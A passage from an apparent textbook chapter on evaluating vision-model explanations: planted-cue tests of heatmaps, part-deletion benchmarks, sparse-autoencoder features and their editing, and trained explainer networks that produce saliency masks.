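*Introduction to Computer Vision* reports a more encouraging result for its marked cars. On unmarked images, the faulty network's Grad-CAM maps were still brightest in the empty corner 92% of the time, and its gradient maps 56% of the time. An engineer who saw this repeatedly would probably investigate. The network may treat a missing marker as evidence for "cat", which would make the corner important even when it is empty. This pattern depends on the marker always being in the same place, so a cue that moves around or covers the whole background would probably not produce it.

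Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. A control group saw only predictions, while the rest also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The median ratings of the faulty network were:

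| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. The heatmaps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the normal network 4 and the faulty one 3, but a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using a faulty network.

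These results limit the practical value of heatmaps for finding shortcuts. An engineer who suspects a cue can test for it more directly by adding it to some images and counting how many answers change. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) measures reliance in a similar way, using one test set with the planted cue and one without it. Heatmaps would be most valuable for finding cues that nobody suspects, but the evidence is weakest for those cues.

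### Removing a bird's parts

A heatmap explains a single image, unlike a spurious score, which describes a network's behaviour over many images. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured the importance of each part of the bird in each image. Their dataset has 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the background objects, lighting and viewpoint vary at random.

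A program draws the birds, so it can redraw the same bird without its beak. A part's importance is the logit for the full image minus the logit for the image without that part. Hesse and colleagues also included birds with missing parts in the training data, so such images are familiar to the network. This answers the main objection to deletion tests on photographs.

Suppose that removing the beak lowers the logit by 5, the wings by 3, the tail by 2, the feet by 1 and the eyes by 0. A heatmap that ranks the wings above the beak but otherwise has the right order gets a rank correlation of 0.9. Other checks keep or remove all the parts that the heatmap marks as important and record whether the predicted species changes. A further check uses heatmaps for two wrong species that share different parts with the bird, and tests whether each heatmap favours the parts its species shares. A method that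 gives the same heatmap for every class would do badly on this check.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. The order of the methods changed between VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, so a result on one network may not hold for another. All the methods were weak at ranking the parts by importance, even when they found the right areas, so a user can trust these heatmaps more for where the evidence is than for how much each part counts.

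The measured importances are not perfect either, because one part can make up for the loss of another. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time relies on the simplifying assumption that each part acts alone.

Known answers can also test the measures used to score heatmaps. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every shape appears with the same mix of backgrounds, so a background cannot reveal the class, and the networks must use the shapes to reach their accuracy of about 99%. They ran ten heatmap methods on four networks and checked which common measures gave the best scores to the heatmaps closest to the known answer.

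Average Drop, a widely used measure, agreed least with the known answers. It keeps only what the heatmap highlights and records how far the network's confidence falls, so a heatmap that highlights the whole image gets a perfect score. Rong and colleagues' ROAD did much better. A new measure that combines ROAD with two others did best on the shapes and about as well as ROAD on FunnyBirds. These results independently support ROAD, but the correct answer again covers the whole shape, when a few corners might be enough to recognise a triangle.

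### From planted cues to natural ones

A white square in a fixed corner is about the easiest cue for a heatmap to reveal, because it has sharp edges, never moves and predicts the class almost perfectly. A method has a serious fault if it misses the square when the network clearly depends on it. Even a method that finds the square may still miss a natural cue such as the lighting, the grain of a scanner or a patient's posture, as the results for blur suggest. Hesse and colleagues accept that their birds do not represent natural images, and recommend testing on natural images as well.

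Some newer benchmarks are more varied. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) plants a coloured patch in 0 to 100% of the training images of dogs, in 17 steps, and trains a new network at each step. Researchers can then check whether an explanation tracks how strongly the network relies on the patch. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes 130 models with 18 kinds of built-in reliance, on things like an object's colour, its background or a person's gender. A setting controls the strength of each reliance. The models are meant to test an AI agent that searches for unsuspected cues by itself, but they could also test heatmaps.

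*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) examines how a network's reliance on a cue can also vary from image to image. A spurious score of 0.9 means the prediction did not switch for one image in ten when the cue appeared. On those images, a heatmap that does not highlight the cue may be right, but a test that uses the same mask for every image would count it as wrong.

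In vision transformers, attention can also move evidence away from the pixels it came from. *Keeping Parts Honest* measured this on natural images by replacing the pixels of one part, such as a bird's wing, with the average colour. In existing transformers that explain their answers by parts, the hidden part kept 75 to 95% of its original evidence, which must have come from the rest of the image. In a model designed to keep the parts separate, it kept 3%. A heatmap based on patch vectors that attention has mixed could therefore highlight a wing when the evidence lay elsewhere. A planted tag would expose this error only if the researchers also covered the tag and checked whether its score disappeared.

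## Compressing a classifier into a few learned visual features

A heatmap over a bird's head shows where the evidence was, but not whether the classifier relied on the red forehead, the shape of the beak or both. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, tried to split a class's logit into a few learned features, each with its own heatmap and its own share of the logit. They wanted explanations like those people give, with a few reasons that apply to many images. Their method learns the features without human labels, so it could also work in fields where people have no expertise.

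### Rebuilding a logit from five numbers

The method trains a small network alongside a classifier whose weights stay fixed. For photographs of birds, the classifier was VGG-19, and the small network took as input the 4,096 numbers in VGG-19's first fully connected layer. Layers of 800, 100 and 5 units reduced these to five features, and a weighted sum of the features was trained to match the classifier's logit for one species. Each species had its own small network because five features could hardly reproduce 200 different logits.

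A feature's contribution to the sum is its weight multiplied by its value. In one photograph of a European goldfinch, two features contributed 63.1 and 15.2, and their heatmaps highlighted golden feathers and a red forehead. People named these features by looking at the heatmaps, because the features are only numbers.

Training minimises

(1/M) Σ (v · E − ŷ)² + β · (1/4096) Σ log(1 + qQₖ) + η · P,

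together with a standard penalty on large weights. In the first term, E holds the five features for one of M training images, v holds their weights, and ŷ is the classifier's logit. The second term measures how well the five features can reconstruct the original 4,096 numbers, with Qₖ as the average squared error for number k. P measures how similar the features are to one another. The constants β and η set the strength of the last two terms, and q sets how quickly the logarithm levels off.

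### What each term prevents

A network trained only to match the logit could do so perfectly by copying it into one feature while the other four did nothing, but this would not explain the classifier's decision. Qi and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a three-feature network with matching the logit as its only objective. Two of the features were nearly identical, and only one was positive.

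The reconstruction term forces the features to carry more information than the logit alone. But some of the 4,096 numbers describe things that have nothing to do with the species, and reconstructing all of them would fill the features with irrelevant detail. The logarithm lets the network give up on some numbers. Suppose the errors for two numbers add up to 10, and q is 1:

| Errors | Sum of errors | Sum of log(1 + error) |
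|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 3.58 |
| 0 and 10 | 10 | 2.40 |

A squared-error loss would treat the two cases alike, but the log penalty favours reconstructing one number exactly and ignoring the other. Qi and colleagues call their network a sparse reconstruction autoencoder because it reconstructs only some of its inputs.

P is the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of features, calculated from their values across the training images. It is 1 for two features that are always proportional and 0 for two that are never active on the same image. Without this term, several features might repeat the same information. But the term depends only on the features' values, so two features could have low similarity and still highlight the same part of the bird.

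### Tests on birds and rooms

Qi and colleagues tested the method on 200 bird species and on ten kinds of room, such as kitchens and bedrooms. For each class, they replaced the classifier's logit with the small network's version, kept the other logits unchanged and checked whether the predicted class stayed the same.

They also measured the spread and overlap of the heatmaps. Spread is the entropy of a heatmap over 15 labelled parts of the bird and the background, so a heatmap confined to one part scores 0. Overlap is 0 when the heatmaps are uncorrelated and would be 2.76 for five identical ones.

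| Method | Decisions kept, birds | Decisions kept, rooms | Overlap, birds | Spread, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.99% | 94.79% | 0.66 | 1.97 |
| Matching the logit only | 100.0% | 94.86% | 0.98 | 2.44 |
| Matching and reconstructing everything | 99.98% | 93.29% | 0.88 | 2.20 |
| Reconstructing only | 69.28% | 88.42% | 0.63 | 2.12 |
| Sparse linear selection | 71.53% | 88.55% | 1.21 | 2.11 |
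| One heatmap for the class | – | – | – | 2.57 |

The sparse linear selection approximates the logit, which usually lies between 0 and 50, with a weighted sum of a few of the 4,096 numbers. In a test on 30 species, its average error was 3.70 with eight numbers and 1.03 with 232. The full method's average error on all 200 species was 0.17. A few of the original numbers are therefore not enough, and the five features have to combine many of them.

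The 99.99% is easier to reach than it seems because each species was tested on 8 to 10 photographs of that species and 2,000 of others. A network that always gave a low logit would rarely change the decision on those 2,000. The rooms are a harder test because about a fifth of the images belonged to the class in question. About one decision in 20 changed there.

For birds, the extra terms made the heatmaps more concentrated. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, their spread of 1.97 is equivalent to an even spread over about 7 of the 16 regions, compared with 13 for a single heatmap of the class. For rooms, where the regions were labelled objects, the improvement was very small (2.72 against 2.76). Qi and colleagues point out that the room images have hundreds of object labels, and that a feature for "bed" may also cover the pillow and the blanket.

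Another test asked whether the highlighted regions contain enough evidence for the classifier. For 30 species, Qi and colleagues blacked out every pixel whose heatmap score was below a threshold, filled the gaps with an inpainting program and classified the result. The classifier was right on 88.0% of the whole photographs. Its accuracy on the masked ones was:

| Threshold, as a share of the highest score | Five feature heatmaps | One heatmap for the class |
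|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| 5% | 84.3% | 67.4% |
| 10% | 77.7% | 54.8% |
| 30% | 41.0% | 18.3% |

The five heatmaps preserved much more of the classifier's accuracy than one did at every threshold. But five heatmaps probably leave more of the photograph visible, and showing more of a bird makes it easier to recognise. Comparing them with equal visible areas would separate the effect of the heatmaps' quality from that of their size.

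### Matching the logit is not sharing the computation

The small network is a side branch that the classifier never uses. The results suggest that it can reproduce the logit accurately while computing it differently from the classifier. The network trained only to match the logit preserved as many of the classifier's decisions as the full method did, although it learned different features.

Matching the logit doesn't show which features are right, because different sets of features can match it equally well. Suppose two features have the values 6 and 2, and the logit is their sum, 8. They can be replaced with two new features, the sum of the old ones and their difference, which have the values 8 and 4. Weights of 1 and 0 on the new features again give a logit of 8. Both descriptions match the logit on every image, but in the first, two features contribute 6 and 2, while in the second, a single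 feature contributes all 8.

Of such descriptions, the reconstruction and similarity terms favour those with distinct and informative features. This makes an explanation easier to read, but neither term measures how the classifier combines its 4,096 numbers. The contributions of 63.1 and 15.2 for the goldfinch therefore describe the small network's sum. To show that they also describe the classifier, Qi and colleagues would have had to remove the evidence for the red forehead from the classifier's own layer and check that the logit fell by about 15.

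A feature can also mean different things in different images. Only male downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head. In the network for this species, one feature highlighted that spot on males but stripes on the head and body of females. Qi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the features capture the bird's key markings, though they concede that the heatmaps for females were less distinct and less concentrated. Someone who had seen only males would name the feature "red spot", which would be wrong for females.

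### How the features become pictures

Qi and colleagues visualize a feature by running a contrastive version of Excitation Backprop from that feature back to the pixels. Sixt and colleagues found that Excitation Backprop gives nearly the same heatmap wherever it starts, and that the contrastive version only partly solves this problem. The five heatmaps for a bird differ, so the starting feature has some influence, but rescaling may exaggerate the differences.

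A faithful set of features could therefore still have misleading pictures. Qi and colleagues also drew each of the 4,096 original numbers separately and found an average spread of 1.97, the same as for their five features. They concluded that their features separate the parts of a bird nearly as well as this layer allows. But the limit could equally come from the drawing method, which might blur even a feature that depends on one small part. Covering the forehead and checking whether the value of the "red forehead" feature falls would test the picture without relying on Excitation Backprop.

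The 2017 experiments use only automatic measures, because small changes to the settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge. The experiments do not show whether the five heatmaps help people understand the classifier or predict its output. A journal version, *Embedding deep networks into visual explanations*, appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021.

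### Sparse autoencoders with thousands of features

More recent work also breaks a layer into readable features, but uses thousands of them and does not tie them to one class. A sparse autoencoder takes the vector x that a vision transformer computes for one patch and turns it into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), x̂ = Df + b.

W and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned constants. Each column of D is the direction in which one feature pushes the patch's vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the features' total size:

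‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f.

"Sparse" here means that few features are active at once, whereas in Qi and colleagues' network it means that few inputs are reconstructed.

People interpret a feature by looking at the images and patches that activate it most, but a name based on a few images can easily be wrong. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on CLIP and on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without text. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to Brazilian images, but a search of ImageNet showed that lamps activated it most.

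The main advantage over a side branch is that researchers can edit a feature inside the model. Stevens and colleagues encode a patch's vector, record the reconstruction error, change one feature, decode the result, add the error back and run the rest of the model. Suppose the patch's vector x is (2.1, 1), and two active features, each with value 1, have directions (1, 1) and (1, 0). The reconstruction is (2, 1) and the error is (0.1, 0). Switching off the feature with direction (1, 1) leaves (1, 0), and adding the error back gives (1.1, 0). Without this correction, the output might change merely because the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect.

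Stevens and colleagues report that editing features for bird markings changed the predicted species as expected. In a task that labels every pixel, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without changing the rest of the scene. These examples show that some features work as their names suggest, but larger tests are needed to find out how many do.

### Does changing a feature change the output?

Researchers find features in language models by how their values vary with a behaviour, but use them by editing them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) describes how a feature can vary with a behaviour without affecting it when edited. The feature contributions in Qi and colleagues' method carry the same risk, since they come from a sum fitted to the classifier's outputs.

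Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the divergence on a convolutional network that sorts aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. From the autoencoder's 8,192 features, Sharma picked eight that seemed to represent parts such as landing gear or cabin windows, and took the 50 patches that activated each one most. Sharma then blurred the area around each patch in one test, and set the feature to zero throughout the network's last feature maps in another.

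| Change | Average fall in the correct logit | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the area around the feature's patch | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random area | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Switch off the feature | 0.098 | 0% |
| Switch off a random feature | 0.000 | 0% |

The features pointed to regions that mattered, but removing the features themselves had almost no effect. Sharma suggests that the classifier spreads its evidence over many features, so the others make up for the missing one. The blurring test also removes much more than one feature, because it blurs up to 9 of the 49 positions in the feature map, and blurring the landing gear damages everything near it. The random areas probably contained more sky, which would exaggerate the difference. Someone who had seen only the blurring results could have concluded that the "landing gear" feature was decisive. Qi and colleagues' masking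 test could lead to the same mistake, because it changes regions of the image and not the features.

Turning a feature up can have a larger effect. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set one CLIP feature at a time to a very high value in every patch and recorded how the model's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their score is the sum of the squared changes, which is close to 1 if all the probability moves to one word and about 1/n if it spreads evenly over n words that were unlikely before. They tested 12,000 of the autoencoder's 49,152 features. Of those tested, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word.

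A score above 0.1 does not show that the feature has the meaning people gave it. For example, a feature that pushed equally towards "carrot" and "organization" would score about 0.5. Joseph and colleagues also acknowledge that such extreme values may put the model in a state far from any that ordinary images produce, which could explain why most features had weak or scattered effects.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the apparent meaning of features with their effect, using 65,536 features from another CLIP model. A program named each feature by matching its activity across many images to a list of 1,197 concepts, and the quality of the match was the feature's interpretability score. They then turned the feature up while LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, described a blank white picture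 in one word. The closer this word was to the feature's name, the higher the feature's steerability score.

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| High interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |

"High" means above the average for all features, so the 18.84% doesn't show how many features are useful in absolute terms. About 49% of the interpretable features were steerable, compared with 41% of the others. A clear name is therefore weak evidence that editing the feature will produce what the name suggests, at least when the test is one word about a blank picture.

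Although the autoencoder learned from ImageNet, it had no feature for between 27% and 45% of the concepts in two lists related to ImageNet. Kulkarni and colleagues removed the least useful features and trained new ones for concepts that users name in advance. This raised interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% on average. However, the method gives up part of the original aim, because users can name only concepts they already suspect.

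Editing groups of features has given better results. CLIP can mistake a photographed object for a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on the picture. Joseph and colleagues found 495 features that were more active on images with added words and switched them off. Accuracy on such images rose from 54% to 79% on one benchmark and by four to six percentage points on two others, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.7 points. This is good evidence that the group carries information about written words that CLIP uses. It also fits Sharma's suggestion that the evidence is spread over many features, which makes it harder to give a faithful explanation with only five.

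The gains were smaller for less distinct cues. Joseph and colleagues switched off features for blond hair when classifying celebrities' gender, and features for land or water backgrounds when classifying birds. At the best of 12 layers, accuracy on the group of images that CLIP handled worst rose from 77.8% to 81.1% for faces and from 22.4% to 24.6% for birds. Seven of the layers brought no improvement for birds. When they allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to four points, the best results were 86.7% for faces and 36.6% for birds.

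### Turning an edited feature back into an image

Two features can be active on the same patches, and so produce heatmaps that look the same, but represent different things, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. To tell such features apart, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, edit a feature and draw the result with a separate network trained to turn patch vectors back into images. One feature's strongest examples showed birds with pale tails, often in flight, so it might have stood for the colour, the pose or flying. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested it stood for the colour.

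To find out whether such images help, they gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, some evidence about a feature and two new photographs, and asked which of the two activated the feature more. They used 1,000 features for each dataset and model, with five pairs of photographs per feature. These are the results for DINOv3, where guessing would score 50%:

| Evidence about the feature | North American birds | ImageNet |
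|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongest examples | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongest examples and edited images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding edited images to the strongest and weakest examples raised the language model's accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model, and lowered it in the eighth. Adding photographs in which the feature is weak helped more and requires no editing. Many features remain hard to identify, since the language model was wrong in about a quarter of cases even with all the evidence.

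Gu and colleagues also fed the edited images back into the vision model and checked whether the feature had moved in the intended direction. It had in 64.4% of cases for features of single patches and in 87.0% for features of the whole image, which they edited by combining many patch features. The remaining images failed to show the intended change, even if they looked natural. These failures may come from the autoencoder or from the network that draws the image, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't measure how much the feature matters to the predicted class, so even a correct image shows only what the feature responds to.

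## Training a second network to draw the explanation

Removing parts of an image can produce a heatmap as well as test one. A program can search for the region that matters most to a model's answer, but this usually takes a hundred or more runs of the model per image. An explainer network learns to output the region in one step. Its encoder turns the image into feature maps or patch vectors, and its decoder enlarges these into a mask, a grid of numbers from 0 (remove the pixel) to 1 (keep it). The explainer is trained to produce masks that preserve or destroy the model's decision, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

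Most explainers no longer run the model once they are trained. This makes them fast, but the heatmap can reflect the model only as far as the explainer has learned how the model behaves.

### Keeping and destroying the evidence

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, distinguished two kinds of image region. One is the smallest region that lets the classifier recognise a class, and the other is the smallest region whose removal prevents recognition. In a photograph of several seals, part of one seal's face was enough for recognition, but preventing it meant removing much more. They trained an explainer network to find one mask that serves both purposes.

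For an image X and a mask M, let Φ(X, M) = M·X + (1 − M)·A be the edited image, where A is a replacement picture such as a blurred copy. Let f be the classifier's probability for the chosen class. The loss is

L = λ₁ TV(M) + λ₂ AV(M) − log f(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃ f(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄.

- TV(M), the total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, which discourages ragged masks.
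- AV(M) is the average mask value, which discourages large masks.
- The logarithm penalises a mask if the classifier no longer recognises the class from what the mask keeps.
- The last term penalises a mask if the classifier still recognises the class from everything else. With λ₄ = 0.3, a probability of 0.01 still counts as 0.25, so training keeps pushing small probabilities down.

Suppose the smoothness term is left out and the other weights and the exponent are all 1. Four masks for a photograph of a dog might score as follows:

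| Mask keeps | Area | Probability from kept part | Probability from the rest | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.12 |
| The whole dog | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| The head | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 5.51 |

The head is smaller and nearly sufficient, but the whole dog wins because the classifier can still recognise the dog from its body.

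The encoder was a pretrained ResNet-50 with fixed weights. A learned vector for each class scaled down the features at positions that did not match the class, and the decoder enlarged the result with transposed convolutions. Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate explainer for each of three classifiers, using 250,000 ImageNet photographs. Each explainer could process more than 100 images a second.

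### One mask per class

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained an explainer that outputs a mask for every class at once. They used photographs that often contain several labelled objects. During training, they merge the masks of the classes present into one mask m, taking the largest value at each pixel, and merge all the other masks into n. The loss is

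L = C(m) + λₑ E(1 − m) + λₐ [mean(m) + mean(n) + B] + λₜ [TV(m) + TV(n)].

C measures the classifier's error over all classes when its input is only the part of the image that m keeps. E is the negative entropy of the classifier's output for the rest of the image, (1/K) Σ p log p over the K classes. It is lowest when all classes are equally probable, so the rest of the image should not favour any class. B penalises a class's mask if it covers less than a minimum area or more than a maximum. Removed pixels become black.

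Stalder and colleagues tested whether the masks were specific to a class by applying different masks to the same photographs and recording the average probability VGG-16 assigned to the animal in them. Without a mask, this average was 72.8% for cats and 58.0% for dogs.

| Method | Cats, cat mask | Cats, dog mask | Dogs, dog mask | Dogs, cat mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues | 60.6% | 6.3% | 57.6% | 5.9% |
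| Grad-CAM | 43.7% | 9.0% | 41.9% | 8.2% |
| RISE | 49.6% | 41.9% | 45.1% | 23.7% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 72.6% | 59.2% | 61.2% | 57.6% |

Their masks kept most of the evidence for the right animal and almost none for the wrong one. The last row may be unfair to Dabkowski and Gal's method, because Stalder and colleagues used only its loss and trained their own architecture.

The masks also matched hand-drawn outlines fairly well in some settings. For VGG-16 on the VOC-2007 photographs, pixel accuracy was 74.6%, against 70.5% for Grad-CAM and 66.3% for an empty mask. For ResNet-50 on COCO-2014, a larger dataset, it was 65.3%, below both Grad-CAM (67.3%) and an empty mask (70.4%). After up to 12 hours of training on VOC-2007, the second network produced masks for 210 photographs in 8 seconds, while RISE took 75 minutes.

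### Learning the order in which regions matter

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how a heatmap ranks pixels. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) introduces AHA (Amortized Hybrid Attribution), which trains an explainer to improve these scores directly.

AHA uses the vision transformer DINOv3 as its encoder. It takes patch vectors from four of the encoder's layers, combines them with a learned vector for the class, and passes them to a decoder. The decoder gradually merges and enlarges them into a heatmap with one score per pixel. Training changes only the decoder and the class vectors.

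The difficulty is that sorting has no useful derivative. A slight change in one score usually leaves the order as it was, and then suddenly swaps two regions. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking, in which each region can be partly in first place and partly in second. For N regions with scores aᵢ, it sets up N evenly spaced target values pⱼ = 1, (N−1)/N, …, 1/N, and calculates how well each region fits each place:

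Lᵢⱼ = −(aᵢ − pⱼ)².

It adds random noise so that training tries different orders, then divides by a temperature τ. Next, it takes exponentials and alternately rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. The result gives each region's share of each place.

If two regions have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, with a temperature of 0.1 and no noise, the first region gets 92% of first place and the second gets 8%. The first deletion step then replaces 92% of the first region and 8% of the second. With scores of 0.7 and 0.6, the shares would be 62% and 38%, so the step would split the deletion more evenly between the regions. Small changes to the scores change the edited image smoothly, so the network can learn better scores through backpropagation. Clearly separated scores also concentrate each deletion on one region, which discourages vague heatmaps.

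The loss is the soft deletion score minus the soft insertion score, plus a small penalty for isolated peaks. Ranking every pixel would be slow, so training averages the heatmap over a grid of 7 × 7 to 28 × 28 regions and evaluates 16 steps of each curve. For more accuracy, a user can train the decoder for a few more steps on the image being explained, using the same loss, but this requires running the image model.

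Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, using the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They averaged the scores over black, grey and blurred fillings:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
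| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

TIS runs the transformer on many subsets of its patches, and MDA searches for the best patch order for each image. AHA matched or beat MDA in about a thousandth of the time, but TIS was better on insertion unless AHA refined its heatmap. On ConvNeXt Small, a convolutional network, AHA did much better than Grad-CAM on deletion (0.174 against 0.275) but worse on insertion (0.591 against 0.627), even after refinement. This fits the earlier finding that sharp heatmaps tend to do well on deletion and diffuse ones on insertion.

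Each new model needs its own explainer. Training one for ViT-B/16 took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. With this time included, AHA is faster overall than MDA after about 1,200 images and faster than TIS after about 14,000.

### Scoring well on the training measure

A low deletion score is weak evidence that a method is faithful if the method was trained to optimise that score. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) acknowledges this about its own result. Its algorithm learned scores for the patches of one photograph of a dog and a cat, and did well on the measure it had optimised. The paper concludes only that the algorithm also works on vision transformers.

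Schinagl and colleagues therefore used other tests, on 5,000 photographs. On ROAD, which fills in removed pixels more naturally, unrefined AHA scored 0.555, ahead of TIS (0.543) and MDA (0.498). On MAS, which also takes the size of the attribution scores into account, AHA scored 0.471 and MDA 0.497. AHA also came close to MDA at outlining objects. These results suggest that AHA's performance does not come merely from exploiting one way of removing pixels. But ROAD and MAS both rely on removing pixels, and outlining objects doesn't test faithfulness.

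The transfer experiment by Schinagl and colleagues raises a further doubt, because it shows that a heatmap can score very well without any information about the particular model. They trained an explainer for ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, and used its heatmaps to explain ViT-B/16. Its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for an explainer trained on ViT-B/16. MDA scored only 0.624, even though it had optimised each heatmap for ViT-B/16. Much of the score probably comes from outlining the object precisely, which MDA cannot do because it ranks whole patches. Schinagl and colleagues see the transfer as an advantage because it reduces the need for retraining, and they suggest that accurate classifiers rely on similar evidence.

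The randomisation test would need a change here, because AHA no longer runs the model, so scrambling the model's weights cannot alter an unrefined AHA heatmap. Researchers would have to train a new explainer on the scrambled model and compare the two. Schinagl and colleagues did not do this, but they made a similar comparison by planting a cue. They trained ViT-B/16 further on ImageNet with a white circle in every photograph of sunglasses, and it then correctly classified every photograph of sunglasses with a circle. The old explainer still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. Over five refinement steps on the changed model, the highlighting moved to the circle. They show this only in examples, but users should still refine or retrain the explainer after any further training of the model.

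### Training towards ten measures

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to satisfy ten faithfulness measures at once, including deletion and insertion. They proved that a heatmap would be optimal on all ten if, across any sets of regions, the sum of its scores in each set correlated as strongly as possible with the change in the model's output when that set is removed.

This seems to conflict with Shanklin and colleagues' proof that faithfulness measures can reverse each other's rankings, but Guo and colleagues assume that such a heatmap exists, and often it does not. No set of scores can satisfy both comparisons in the earlier example of a dog's head, legs and tail. Removing only the legs lowered the probability by 0.25 and removing only the head lowered it by 0.1, so the legs should score higher than the head. But removing the head and tail lowered it by 0.7 and removing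 the legs and tail lowered it by 0.3, so the head should score higher than the legs.

DeepFaith can still look for a good compromise. For ImageNet, it first makes heatmaps of 20,000 photographs with 14 existing methods. It drops near-duplicates and any heatmap that falls below a threshold on any of the ten measures. A transformer then learns from the remaining heatmaps with the loss

L = α · L_imitation + (1 − α) · L_correlation.

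The imitation loss rewards similarity to the selected heatmaps, and the correlation loss rewards the property in the theorem. Training starts with α near 1 and gradually lowers it towards 0.

Guo and colleagues tested DeepFaith on 12 tasks with images, text and tables. It had the best average rank across ten measures in every task, though it tied with other methods on two text tasks. On ImageNet its average rank was between 3.3 and 4.4 out of 15 methods, so other methods usually beat it on some measures. Guo and colleagues used the same ten measures to select its training heatmaps and to evaluate its results, and their comparisons include no independent test such as a planted cue.

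For DeiT, a vision transformer, they also trained the explainer with each loss alone:

| Training on ImageNet | Deletion | Insertion | Correlation with output changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 0.127 | 0.568 | 0.026 |
| Imitation only | 0.185 | 0.501 | 0.022 |
| Correlation only | 0.380 | 0.552 | −0.047 |

Combining the losses worked best, but the last column, where 1 is perfect, is close to zero in every row. The explainer's heatmaps were therefore far from the ideal heatmap of the theorem. The explainer did much better on a small model of health-survey data, with a correlation of 0.788, perhaps because a few survey answers interact less than the patches of a photograph.

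### Masks that carry the answer

The positions of the pixels a mask keeps can reveal the class even if their contents do not. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that train the explainer together with a second model that predicts the answer from the kept pixels. Such an explainer could keep one pixel in the top left corner for every cat and one in the top right for every dog. The predictor would learn this code and classify every image correctly, although neither pixel shows an animal. To detect such codes, the paper proposes EVAL-X, which scores masks with a predictor trained to work from any subset of the input. That training does not reward the predictor for learning the explainer's code.

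The image explainers described above use a frozen classifier, which cannot learn a new code. But a mask can still exploit the classifier's existing weaknesses. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that makes an almost invisible change to a photograph of a tabby cat but stops the classifier from recognising the cat. To make such masks harder to learn, they penalise ragged masks, produce each mask at a quarter of the image's width and height before enlarging it, and randomly use either a blurred copy of the image or a noisy colour as the replacement picture. Schinagl and colleagues' changing grids serve the same purpose.

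Dabkowski and Gal also checked their masks by cropping. They cut out the smallest rectangle containing the highlighted region, resized it and gave it to the classifier, so that no pattern in the mask could influence the answer. If the rectangle covers a fraction a of the image and the classifier gives the class a probability p, the score is

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log p,

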